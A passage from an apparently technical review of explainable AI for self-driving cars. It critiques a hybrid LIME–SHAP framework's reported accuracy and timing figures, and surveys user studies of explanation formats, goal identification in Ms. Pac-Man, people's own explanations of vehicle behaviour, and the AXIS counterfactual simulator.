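A sounder shortcut would merge the 45 unselected superpixels into one feature. This leaves six features, which form only 64 sets, so their Shapley values can be computed exactly and add up correctly. In the braking example, merging would give both signals 1/2 even with $k=1$. Merging features can change how credit is divided, as it did for the shape detector, but the results would at least be Shapley values of a clearly defined game.

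### Feeding the scores back into the driving policy

The system also uses its explanations to change how the car drives. Tahir and colleagues model driving as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and rewards. The actions in their example are slowing down, going forward and changing lanes. After computing the hybrid attributions, the system adjusts the policy $\pi$:

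$$\pi_{\text{EL}}(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_i^{\text{hybrid}}f_i(s).$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the explanation influences the policy.

The meaning of this sum is unclear when the actions are separate choices. If the system adds the same number to every action's score, the highest-scoring action stays the same. If it adds the number only to the action it has just explained, it may reinforce the choice the policy already made.

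The formula is easier to interpret for a single braking output. Let $\lambda=1/2$, and let each signal be 1 when present and 0 when absent. When both signals are present, the OR rule outputs 1 and the hybrid scores add up to 5/6, so the adjusted output is $1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac56\approx1.42$. If only the car ahead is braking, LIME and SHAP both give that signal the full score of 1, so the adjusted output is 1.5 and the car would brake harder than with both signals present.

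With SHAP values alone, the adjusted output would be 1.5 in both scenes, so the feedback would only multiply the braking by 1.5. The attributions contain no new information about the road, because the system calculates them from the policy and its inputs. An engineer who wanted stronger braking could build it in directly. The feedback also undermines the explanation, which describes the original policy, not the adjusted one that controls the vehicle.

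As evidence, Tahir and colleagues plot the reward the car accumulates over 100 seconds. It reaches about 90 units on a highway, 60 in a city and 40 on rural roads. They don't compare these figures with the unadjusted policy's rewards on the same roads, so the plot can't show whether the feedback helped.

They also say that the system relies on LIME for quick decisions in simple situations and on SHAP in riskier ones, such as at high speed or close to an obstacle. Their algorithm has no such switch, though varying $\alpha$ could provide one. But then attributions would change even if the model's rule and the scene stayed the same. For example, the red light's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0. A passenger watching the scores on a display might conclude that the light had become more important because the car had sped up.

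### The reported accuracy and times

The table shows what Tahir and colleagues report about the explanations. The last column, the percentage saved, follows from their times.

| Network | Explanation accuracy, LIME | Explanation accuracy, hybrid | Time, SHAP | Time, hybrid | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.5 s | 0.28 s | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.7 s | 0.58 s | 17% |
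| SegNet | 0.84 | 0.88 | 4.2 s | 3.92 s | 7% |

Their abstract gives slightly different times for ResNet-50 (0.571 seconds) and SegNet (3.889 seconds).

The researchers state that explanation accuracy improved by 4.7% on average, which matches the table if they mean percentage points. They also state that the hybrid was 9.8% faster than SHAP on average, which does not match the table. The three savings average about 23%, and comparing total times gives a saving of 11% to 12%, depending on which figures one uses.

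For SegNet, the paper reports that LIME alone took 4.0 seconds and the hybrid took 3.92 seconds. But the hybrid first runs LIME on all the features and then does more work, so it can't be faster than LIME alone with the same settings.

The times also seem too short for either method. NVIDIA's benchmark for the Jetson Nano gives 91 images a second for ResNet-18 and 37 for ResNet-50, using half-precision arithmetic and small images. At those speeds, the Nano could run ResNet-18 about 25 times in 0.28 seconds and ResNet-50 about 22 times in 0.58 seconds. LIME's default of 1,000 copies would take 11 seconds with ResNet-18 and 27 with ResNet-50, before any SHAP calculation. Processing copies in batches might help, but it would have to make ResNet-18 about 40 times faster to finish in 0.28 seconds.

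One possible explanation is that the system used very few features. Several of the paper's charts cover just five, described as attributes derived from sensor data. Five features form 32 subsets, which ResNet-18 could process in about 0.35 seconds. That is closer to the reported times, but there would then be no reason for a hybrid, because exact SHAP values would take only 32 model calls, far fewer than LIME makes by default.

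Alternatively, the times may not cover the explanations. The abstract says they include "XAI layers", but the researchers define inference time as preprocessing, running the model and postprocessing, with no term for an explanation. They also report "traditional" times of 0.34, 0.61 and 3.99 seconds, all slightly longer than the hybrid's. If "traditional" means the network without an explanation, adding one should have made the hybrid's times longer, because it requires extra computation.

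Tahir and colleagues consider all three times suitable for use on board. At the 30 metres a second assumed earlier, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.28 seconds and nearly 120 metres in 3.9 seconds. The ResNet-18 figure would be impressive if other researchers could reproduce it, but none seem to have done so yet.

### How could an explanation improve segmentation?

The researchers also report that their framework improved the networks' own results. They measure this partly by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct.

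| Network | IoU, traditional | IoU, proposed | Precision, traditional | Precision, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.9459 | 0.9500 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8665 | 0.8700 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| SegNet | 0.9038 | 0.9100 | 0.945 | 0.935 |

LIME and SHAP don't change the network, so it labels the original image as it did before. Each pair of numbers in the table should therefore be identical. The feedback step can't account for the differences either, because it changes the driving policy, not the pixel labels.

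Something else must have differed between the two versions. The researchers used a tool called Katib to search automatically for good training settings, so the proposed version may have had better ones. The IoU gains could also be due to chance, since they are between 0.004 and 0.006 and the paper reports no repeated training runs that would show how much such scores vary.

Tahir and colleagues attribute SegNet's lower precision to layers their framework adds, which would mean the framework modifies the network. They say their main goal was interpretability, and that a slightly less precise model with explanations is more useful than a more precise one without them. That may be a sensible trade, but neither LIME nor SHAP requires a loss of precision.

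Explanations can change a model's accuracy if developers use them to build the next model. In one example for text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) normalises word scores from LIME, integrated gradients and a method based on language models, takes their average or maximum, and uses the result to guide training.

Developers can also use explanations to choose a model's inputs. Nazat and Abdallah (2024) did this in *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using the VeReMi and Sensor datasets of misbehaving vehicles. They used SHAP, LIME and DALEX, a toolkit with its own measure of importance, to rank the features of six detectors. A feature earned three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. They then trained three new classifiers on the features with the most points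 and compared them with classifiers trained on the top features from each method alone.

The combined list performed about as well as the separate ones. This is unsurprising on VeReMi's two-class task, where all four lists contained the same four features and only LIME's had them in a different order. On Sensor, the combined list had the same five features as LIME's, yet the CatBoost classifier was 82% accurate with the combined list and 80% with LIME's, and the LightGBM classifier was 79% and 76% accurate, respectively. Differences in features can't account for these gaps, which may come from random variation in training. They are several times larger than the IoU gains that Tahir and colleagues report.

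### What the explanation scores measured

Tahir and colleagues report fidelity above 85%, interpretability above 80% and consistency above 70% in their abstract. They describe fidelity as how well the explanations match the model's decision-making, and consistency as how stable the explanations are across different images. They give no formula for any of the three measures.

The hybrid's fidelity gain over LIME depends on how fidelity was measured. LIME fits its coefficients to minimise weighted error, so without a penalty, no mixture of the two linear models can have a lower weighted error on the same copies. For the OR rule, averaging the two models gives an error of 7/48 (0.146), between LIME's 1/9 (0.111) and SHAP's 1/4 (0.25). The hybrid could still beat LIME on a different test, such as hiding the top-ranked features and measuring how much the output changes.

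A faithful explanation should change when the car moves from an empty motorway to a crowded junction, so consistency across different images is not obviously desirable. Measuring stability over repeated runs on the same image would be more informative.

The study had no participants, so it did not test whether people could understand the explanations. Tahir and colleagues show explanations for a street scene in Melbourne, where a vehicle's shadow and the edges of the road contributed strongly to detecting vehicles. They present this as evidence of transparency, but it might equally point to a fault, because a network that relies on shadows could miss cars on an overcast day. An engineer could test this by removing the shadow from the image.

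The researchers overstate what the hybrid does when they say it turns a network from a black box into a "white box", since both methods only observe how outputs respond to altered inputs. They do acknowledge that the framework explains fine details poorly in complex models such as SegNet, and that the computation SHAP requires is still a problem for real-time use.

### When combining explanations helps

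Combining explanations can work, and the mathematics shows when. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, studied weighted averages of attributions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. They proved that for a broad class of measures based on squared error,

$$\text{error of the mixture}=\text{weighted average of the errors}-\text{disagreement},$$

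where the disagreement is the weighted average squared distance between the separate explanations and the mixture. It is never negative, so a mixture is always at least as good as the average of its parts. It can still be worse than the best part. For the OR rule, the average error of LIME and SHAP is 13/72 and the disagreement is 5/144, which gives the 7/48 above.

Decker and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on ordinary photographs, including a gradient-based version of SHAP. They altered parts of each image and measured the squared difference between the output change implied by the attributions and the actual change. Lower values in the table are better, and values can be compared only within a row.

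| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average never beat the best single method, but it often came close, and it can be used without knowing in advance which method is best. The optimised weights did better on every network. To find them, the researchers randomly altered the image 50 times, solved for the weights with the lowest error, and checked the result on 200 new alterations. The best weights differed between networks and between images, and for many methods they covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Using a fixed $\alpha$ for every camera frame would therefore miss most of the benefit.

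The weights also depend on the goal. When Decker and colleagues optimised them for faithfulness, the explanations for four of five networks were more sensitive to small input changes than a plain average. They could optimise for faithfulness and stability together, but this takes more computation. At NVIDIA's speeds, 50 extra runs of ResNet-18 would take more than half a second on a Jetson Nano, about twice the hybrid's whole reported time. Decker and colleagues accept that their method is slower and argue that critical decisions justify the extra time. They also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods will remain in the mixture.

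Averaging also reduces random error, but so does running one method for longer. In the earlier example, LIME's sampling error was about 0.019 with 1,000 copies. If SHAP's error were the same size and independent of LIME's, an equal mix would have an error of about 0.013. LIME alone would have the same error with 2,000 copies. If SHAP's error were only 0.005, the mix would have an error of about 0.010, twice that of SHAP alone.

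When a car runs several networks, the last step of Tahir and colleagues' algorithm is similar to a method that Vascotto and colleagues tested. Vascotto and colleagues, who excluded LIME and SHAP from their mixture as too unstable, averaged explanations of three models: a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. On all five datasets, the average was less stable than the most stable of the three explanations. On the Bank dataset, the average had a stability score of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the neural network's explanation. Vascotto and colleagues also point out that opposite effects can cancel. If two models give a feature 0.2 and the third gives it −0.4, the average is zero, although the feature matters to all three.

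A later hybrid puts LIME and SHAP scores on a common scale before averaging them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used it to explain a model that predicts loan defaults, then checked whether the two methods agreed enough for the average to make sense. The methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked those eight quite differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.43. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Pratama and Tseng concluded that averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third that reflects the scaling rather than a consensus.

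Their system also passed the mixed scores to a small language model, which wrote an explanation in plain English. In the one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk of default, although the scores showed them lowering it. A car that turned attribution scores into sentences for its passengers would need a similar audit.

Multiplying the scores is another option, but this loses their direction, because two negative scores have a positive product. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME and SHAP values and leave open how well the product explains ordinary models.

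Pratama and Tseng suggest combining only the sets of top features, for instance by listing those that both methods select. For the braking car, this list would include both signals but not their order or size. An engineer would learn more from seeing LIME's 1/3 and SHAP's 1/2 side by side, because the gap is a sign that the signals interact.

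## Importance maps tested on people directing a simulated self-driving car

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still not help the person reading it, so researchers have to test explanations by giving people a task. The five drivers in the camera study mostly rated heatmaps and never had to spot a model's mistakes. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people had to spot mistakes. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with advice from an assistant that was wrong about 30% of the time. The assistant explained each suggestion with a sentence, a decision tree or an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a decision. LIME and SHAP results for images often take this form.

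### Choosing turns with an unreliable assistant

The simulated city was a seven-by-seven grid. The car drove itself, but at each junction the participant chose the direction. Roadblocks left only one best route, so a wrong turn meant a U-turn or a detour. Participants could see the car's position and the goal on a small map. The roadblocks moved between tasks, so nobody could memorise a route.

The assistant calculated the shortest route and usually suggested the next turn on it. Otherwise it suggested the opposite direction, and its explanation included something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. In a written sentence, the reason for going straight might be that it hadn't rained the night before. An importance map would highlight the sky, and a decision tree would include a check for something like rush hour. The researchers explained this to participants in advance and asked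 them to do the opposite of any suggestion with an irrelevant explanation, so someone who always noticed the irrelevant detail could take the best route every time.

The first experiment had 30 participants with an average age of 24. After two practice tasks, each completed nine tasks, three with each format, and then ranked the formats.

| Measure | Significant differences | Overall test |
|---|---|---|
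| Wrong advice accepted | More with maps than with sentences | χ²(2) = 12.23, p = 0.002 |
| Consecutive mistakes | More with maps or sentences than with trees | F(2, 74) = 8.03, p < 0.001 |
| Time before choosing | Longer with trees than with maps or sentences | χ²(2) = 24.47, p < 0.001 |
| Preference | Sentences over maps, and maps over trees | F(2, 84) = 35.1, p < 0.001 |

The p-values show that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but don't measure how large the differences are. Participants preferred maps to trees and read them faster, but they were more likely to make consecutive mistakes with maps. Their preferences were also a poor guide to their performance, since those who liked maps best did not do best with them.

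Silva and colleagues divided each person's number of consecutive mistakes by their total number of mistakes, so the result suggests that people recovered from a mistake sooner with trees, not that they made fewer mistakes overall. The researchers think a tree makes it easier to see why the previous choice was wrong.

Participants sometimes accepted wrong advice without misunderstanding the explanation. When the goal was just to the left, some turned left even though they knew the suggestion was wrong, hoping the direct route would be open this time.

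The sentences may also have had an unfair advantage because the first experiment used only six, and a few participants said it was easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule. The researchers later raised the number to 47 and tested the new explanations on 12 people. They found no significant difference in the pattern of results, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the three formats was better than no explanation.

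### Maps drawn by hand

The researchers made every explanation by hand to compare the formats without the flaws of any particular algorithm. This is the main limitation, because the experiment tests importance maps as a form of explanation and does not directly test LIME or SHAP.

The maps also differed from real attributions in content. They marked the suggested direction in green and the rejected ones in red, whereas a SHAP map would show which patches raised or lowered one output. They highlighted the sky only when the advice was wrong, but real attributions are not so reliably linked to mistakes. A model can make a bad decision while relying on the road, or a good one while relying partly on the sky.

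Suppose a real map highlighted the sky in 60% of the cases where the advice was wrong and in 20% of those where it was right. A participant who followed the experiment's rule perfectly would then choose correctly at

$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.8=0.74$$

of the junctions, or 74%. Someone who ignored the explanations and always took the advice would be right 70% of the time. People using hand-drawn maps accepted more wrong advice than people using sentences even though the sign of a mistake was perfectly reliable. Real maps would probably make mistakes harder to spot, but nobody has tested this in the simulated city.

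### Giving people the format they like

The second experiment, with 60 participants, compared ways of choosing the format for each person. The assistant kept two sets of probabilities for the three formats. One set, $d_P$, favoured formats that the participant had asked to see again. The other, $d_T$, favoured formats with which the participant had made few mistakes. A "balanced" assistant mixed them:

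$$d_B=\lambda\,d_P+(1-\lambda)\,d_T .$$

A neural network predicted which way the participant would turn. If it gave the best direction a probability of 0.8, $\lambda$ was 0.8 and the participant's preferences counted most. If it gave a wrong direction a probability of 0.8, $\lambda$ was 0.2 and past performance counted most.

Each participant used the balanced assistant and one of four alternatives, which chose formats by preference alone, chose them by performance alone, chose them at random, or always used sentences. Participants asked to see formats again more often with the preference-only assistant. But they accepted more wrong advice from it than from the balanced assistant (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04). They also accepted more wrong advice from the random assistant than from the balanced one (p = 0.03).

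These results are tentative. Most comparisons involved only 12 people, and the researchers report 20 tests, five for each alternative. One would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Five did, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.038, but none would pass a strict correction for 20 tests, which requires 0.0025. Silva and colleagues also conclude that the balanced assistant is no worse than sentences alone, but they found only that 12 people showed no significant difference, which is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

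### The earlier quiz with 286 people

The same group had earlier compared more explanation formats outside driving. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues gave 286 people a common-sense quiz with an adviser that was right 70% of the time. One question described a person's commute and asked which form of transport would suit it best. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and the researchers again wrote the explanations by hand.

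The format affected how people rated the explanations. On a questionnaire scored out of 210, counterfactuals averaged 177, feature-importance scores 167, no explanation 158 and a table of probabilities 145. But the format had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, how often they accepted wrong advice or how long they took.

People who rated the explanations highly tended to trust the adviser more, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between those ratings and accuracy was only 0.15, so the ratings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy ranks. A correlation this weak does not establish the researchers' claim that explainability improves performance, especially since the groups with explanations did not do significantly better than the group without.

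Participants also rated how much they agreed with each suggestion. When the adviser was wrong, participants shown a decision tree tended to agree with it, while those shown feature-importance scores tended to disagree. Yet both groups accepted the wrong advice about equally often. The researchers infer that people may accept advice even when they disagree with it, perhaps because the adviser gave no indication of uncertainty. They present this as an idea for further study, because each rating came from a single question.

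The format of the explanations affected acceptance of wrong advice in the driving experiment but not in the quiz. One likely reason is that the quiz explanations contained no agreed sign of a mistake. When the adviser was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer, so no format could reveal the error to someone who didn't already know the right answer. In the driving task, every bad explanation contained a sign that participants had learned to look for, and they may have noticed it more easily in a sentence than in a picture. The quiz also had only about 36 people per format, which may have been too few to detect modest differences.

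### Identifying a goal from a map of the next action

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a feature-attribution map produced by an algorithm. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a scene from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

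| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Feature-attribution map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The last three columns show participants' average ratings from 1 to 5. Participants rated their understanding almost equally for the videos and for the next action described in words, although they got nearly twice as many answers right with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest on every question but got more answers right with them than with two of the other explanations.

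With 400 answers, the 22.5% for the maps is within the range expected from guessing. But participants don't seem to have guessed at random, because their most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, they most often thought it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from the parts the network relies on. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers, and only 24% of those were correct.

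The maps came from a method called SARFA, introduced by Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*. SARFA alters one part of the scene at a time and measures two things. $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chosen action's value relative to the other actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K$ is 1 if the agent's preferences among the other actions stay the same, and falls towards 0 the more they change. The score is

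$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

This formula shows why such a map may reveal little about an agent's goal. Suppose a ghost is to the left of two agents. The one that wants to survive moves right, and the one that wants to lose a life moves left. If removing the ghost lowers $p$ for the chosen move from 0.8 to 0.3 in both cases and leaves the other preferences unchanged, then $\Delta p=0.5$, $K=1$ and the ghost scores 0.67 for both agents. Both maps therefore highlight the ghost equally, although the agents have opposite goals. SHAP values for the chosen move would have the same problem, because the ghost makes that move more likely in both cases.

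The speed controller's SHAP values likewise did not show the purpose of an action. A video of what happens next gives more evidence of that purpose, so it's not surprising that the videos did best.

The test was therefore hard for SARFA, a method designed to explain single actions. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the study included no attention checks after the opening questions, and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals. These problems could have lowered the scores for all four explanations.

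### Objective tasks and self-ratings

A rating of 5 for "understanding" shows only that someone feels they have understood, and that feeling can come from an explanation that is short, familiar or in line with what they already believed. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings show people's opinions but not whether an explanation works for a given purpose. They recommend also measuring what people can do with the explanation, for example by asking them to predict an agent's next action, identify its goal or say what would have to change for it to act differently.

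Researchers still rarely test these explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining learned agents, of which only 16 included any study with people.

If researchers combine ratings and task results into one score, good ratings can hide poor results. In the Ms. Pac-Man test, describing the next action in words would look nearly as good as showing the videos if judged on understanding alone. In the driving experiment, an assistant designed to maximise approval would have shown people formats that led them to accept more wrong advice. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a similar case, a pilot study on images in which all participants found LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, but answered 25% more questions correctly with the paper's own method, which uses decision trees.

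Ratings still matter when choosing an explanation format, because people may ignore even a useful explanation if they find it tiresome. In Silva and colleagues' driving study, trees had an advantage on consecutive mistakes, but participants liked them least.

Objective tasks can mislead too. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people may be able to guess an agent's next action without an explanation, and that a team can complete a task without one. Adding a comparison group that gets no explanation, or testing people before and after they get one, helps with this. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after receiving an explanation, so the researchers could measure the improvement. In a related paper by the same group, which Silva and colleagues cite, people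 preferred explanations in language but predicted behaviour better with decision trees.

Automatic scores such as fidelity cannot replace tests with people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases in which people worked with an AI system and different versions of Shapley values. The usual measures of explanation quality did not match how well people's decisions turned out.

### Where explanations have helped

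SARFA maps, which failed in Ms. Pac-Man, did help people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave 40 skilled players 15 puzzles each, some with a map of the pieces that mattered most to a chess engine's move. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 57% without any map, and they were about ten seconds faster with the SARFA maps.

With maps from two other methods, players solved only 41% and 25%. The paper's text describes the second method as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its figures. If the figures are right, a poor map is worse than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that one method confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the move.

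Chess suits these maps because the player has to find the next move, which is what the map explains, and because the engine is much stronger than the player, so following its hints usually helps. Unlike the driving experiment, the chess test did not measure whether a map helps people notice bad advice.

Attributions can also help people with technical knowledge find a fault. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations generated by LIME, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the fault was unusually easy to see because the snow covered large, recognisable patches of the image, and the study had no control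 group that saw the predictions again without explanations.

Experts also seem to want more from attributions than novices do. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked ten novices and ten experts to produce and interpret explanations of models that use tables of data. Sixteen of the 20 managed this with KernelSHAP. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, and experts were more critical of their detail and completeness, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study does not show that the explanations helped people catch a model's mistakes.

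The best evidence from a real car concerns a different kind of explanation. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the last part of a planning network so that its choices depended on named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A screen in the car showed an experienced safety driver the probability of each situation.

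On a closed course, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The screen instead suggested that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place. In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious, which was justified because the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate set of safety rules had stopped the car.

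In both cases the explanation was useful because someone checked it against the car's behaviour. The named situations were not reliable descriptions of the road by themselves, since only 23% of those in the network's output were really present in tests on recorded data. Kenny and colleagues also showed the events to 120 people online. Those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first theory than those who saw generic ones (3.37 against 5.46 on average). The difference is large, but it measures agreement with a statement, not the ability to predict what the car will do next.

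### The missing test of LIME and SHAP

No published experiment seems to have tested whether real LIME or SHAP explanations of driving decisions help people perform a task. The closest is a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which eight people rated how persuasive they found LIME's explanations of small driving models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, lists its examples of LIME and SHAP driving research as aimed at developers. Its examples of user studies use other kinds of explanation.

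Such an experiment would be feasible. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) describes a similar one for time series data, with 20 people given LIME explanations, 20 given SHAP explanations and 20 given none. Researchers could set up the same three groups in Silva and colleagues' simulated city, replace the scripted assistant with a trained network, and count how often each group accepted wrong advice.

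A fourth group could get ideal maps made by hand. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested 43 people with machine-learning experience on images of vehicles, and included a similar "oracle" condition alongside two real map methods. If people missed the network's mistakes even with ideal maps, the problem would likely be the map format. If they caught the mistakes with ideal maps but not with LIME's or SHAP's, the cause would be the algorithms or the cues the network uses.

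## How people themselves explain a car's behaviour

For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked people to explain a car's behaviour in their own words, and then asked other people to rate the explanations. The researchers in the navigation and Ms. Pac-Man experiments had instead chosen what form the explanations took.

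Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish several kinds of explanation. A teleological explanation gives a purpose, as in "the car stopped to let pedestrians cross". A mechanistic explanation gives an earlier event or condition that led to the action, as in "the car stopped because pedestrians stepped into the road". A counterfactual explanation describes how things could have gone differently, as in "if nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped". They class SHAP as mechanistic and see no straightforward way to get a purpose from it.

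### Writing and rating explanations

In the first study, 54 people watched short overhead animations of a blue car in traffic. The 14 scenarios included merging into a queue, giving way at a roundabout and braking for a ball that rolls into the road. Each participant saw seven of them and was told where the car was heading. In response to four prompts per scenario, participants described the car's actions, explained why it chose these actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

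In the second study, 382 other people each watched one scenario and rated 13 of the explanations, not including the plain descriptions. They rated how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, to other road users, and to the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score. Participants also rated, separately, whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

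Answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts scored slightly higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt (by 0.09 and 0.10 in the researchers' statistical model), so the purpose prompt had no advantage over the mechanism prompt. Because 73% of the rated explanations mixed at least two kinds, the evidence in favour of purpose comes from what people wrote rather than from the prompts. Whichever prompt an explanation answered, the best predictor of its quality and trust ratings was how much it seemed to refer to the car's goals. But the same person gave all these ratings, so liking an explanation may have raised its score for purpose.

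The comparison put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, but the raters judged every answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did. The raters also did not know where the car was heading, so an explanation that mentioned its goal may have told them something new. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Celar and Byrne in which people preferred counterfactuals to mechanistic explanations, though those experiments concerned a simple blood-alcohol calculation.

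People seem to describe a car's behaviour in terms of purpose without being asked to. Among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to". *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reports similar language from people who use semi-autonomous cars. One user described the system as trying to "figure out" the way and then seeming to "commit" to the wrong road.

Half of the writers in the first study read that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only "car". The wording made no detectable difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much purpose raters saw in them. The questions the raters answered always called the car self-driving, so the study can't show whether they would have judged a human driver's purposes differently.

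The study also does not show whether a statement of purpose helps people predict what a car will do. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding poorly predicted how well they identified the agent's goal.

### One lane change, explained three ways

Suppose a car is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. A second car cuts in from the left and slows sharply to turn right, and the first car moves into the left lane. A third car is waiting at the junction. Assume that the first car's planner changes lanes only if the second car both cuts in and slows down, and that neither happens in the SHAP baseline.

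| Explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attributions: cutting in 1/2, slowing down 1/2, waiting car 0 | How much did each feature contribute to the decision? |
| Counterfactual: if the other car had not cut in, the first car would have stayed in its lane | What would have happened if the scene had been different? |
| Purpose: the car changed lanes to avoid being held up | What was the lane change meant to achieve? |

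As with the earlier braking rules, the attributions would also be 1/2 each if either event alone were enough, but the counterfactual would then be false. The counterfactual would also be true of a planner that changed lanes to avoid a collision. The purpose does not identify which car caused the problem, but it applies to more situations. For example, a planner that minimises delay should also overtake a slow lorry, which a passenger would not expect from either of the other explanations.

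### Testing alternatives in a simulator

Four of the same researchers built AXIS, which uses a language model to write such explanations (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). When a user asks a question, such as why the car changed lanes, the language model receives a written record of the vehicles' movements and sends a query to a driving simulator. The model can use the query to remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently from a chosen moment, or look up what one was doing.

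The simulator reruns the scene with the car's own planner in control. It returns the new movements and the car's reward, split into parts such as the time taken to reach the goal. The language model then drafts an explanation and can send another query, for up to ten rounds. For the lane change above, queries from the model DeepSeek-R1 showed that the car stayed in its lane when the other car was either prevented from cutting in or removed.

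The researchers tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenarios. Five scenarios involved ordinary driving: two lane changes, a turn at a crossroads, a roundabout and a merge into a queue. In two others, another car behaved irrationally. It stopped and then drove on into a collision in one, and weaved between lanes in the other. In the last three, a building or another car hid a relevant vehicle.

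The language model Claude 3.5 evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the researchers' own description of the scene. It also used the explanation to choose the car's goal and next manoeuvre, with four options for each. Each cell shows the result for a language model alone, then with AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Manoeuvre accuracy |
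|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

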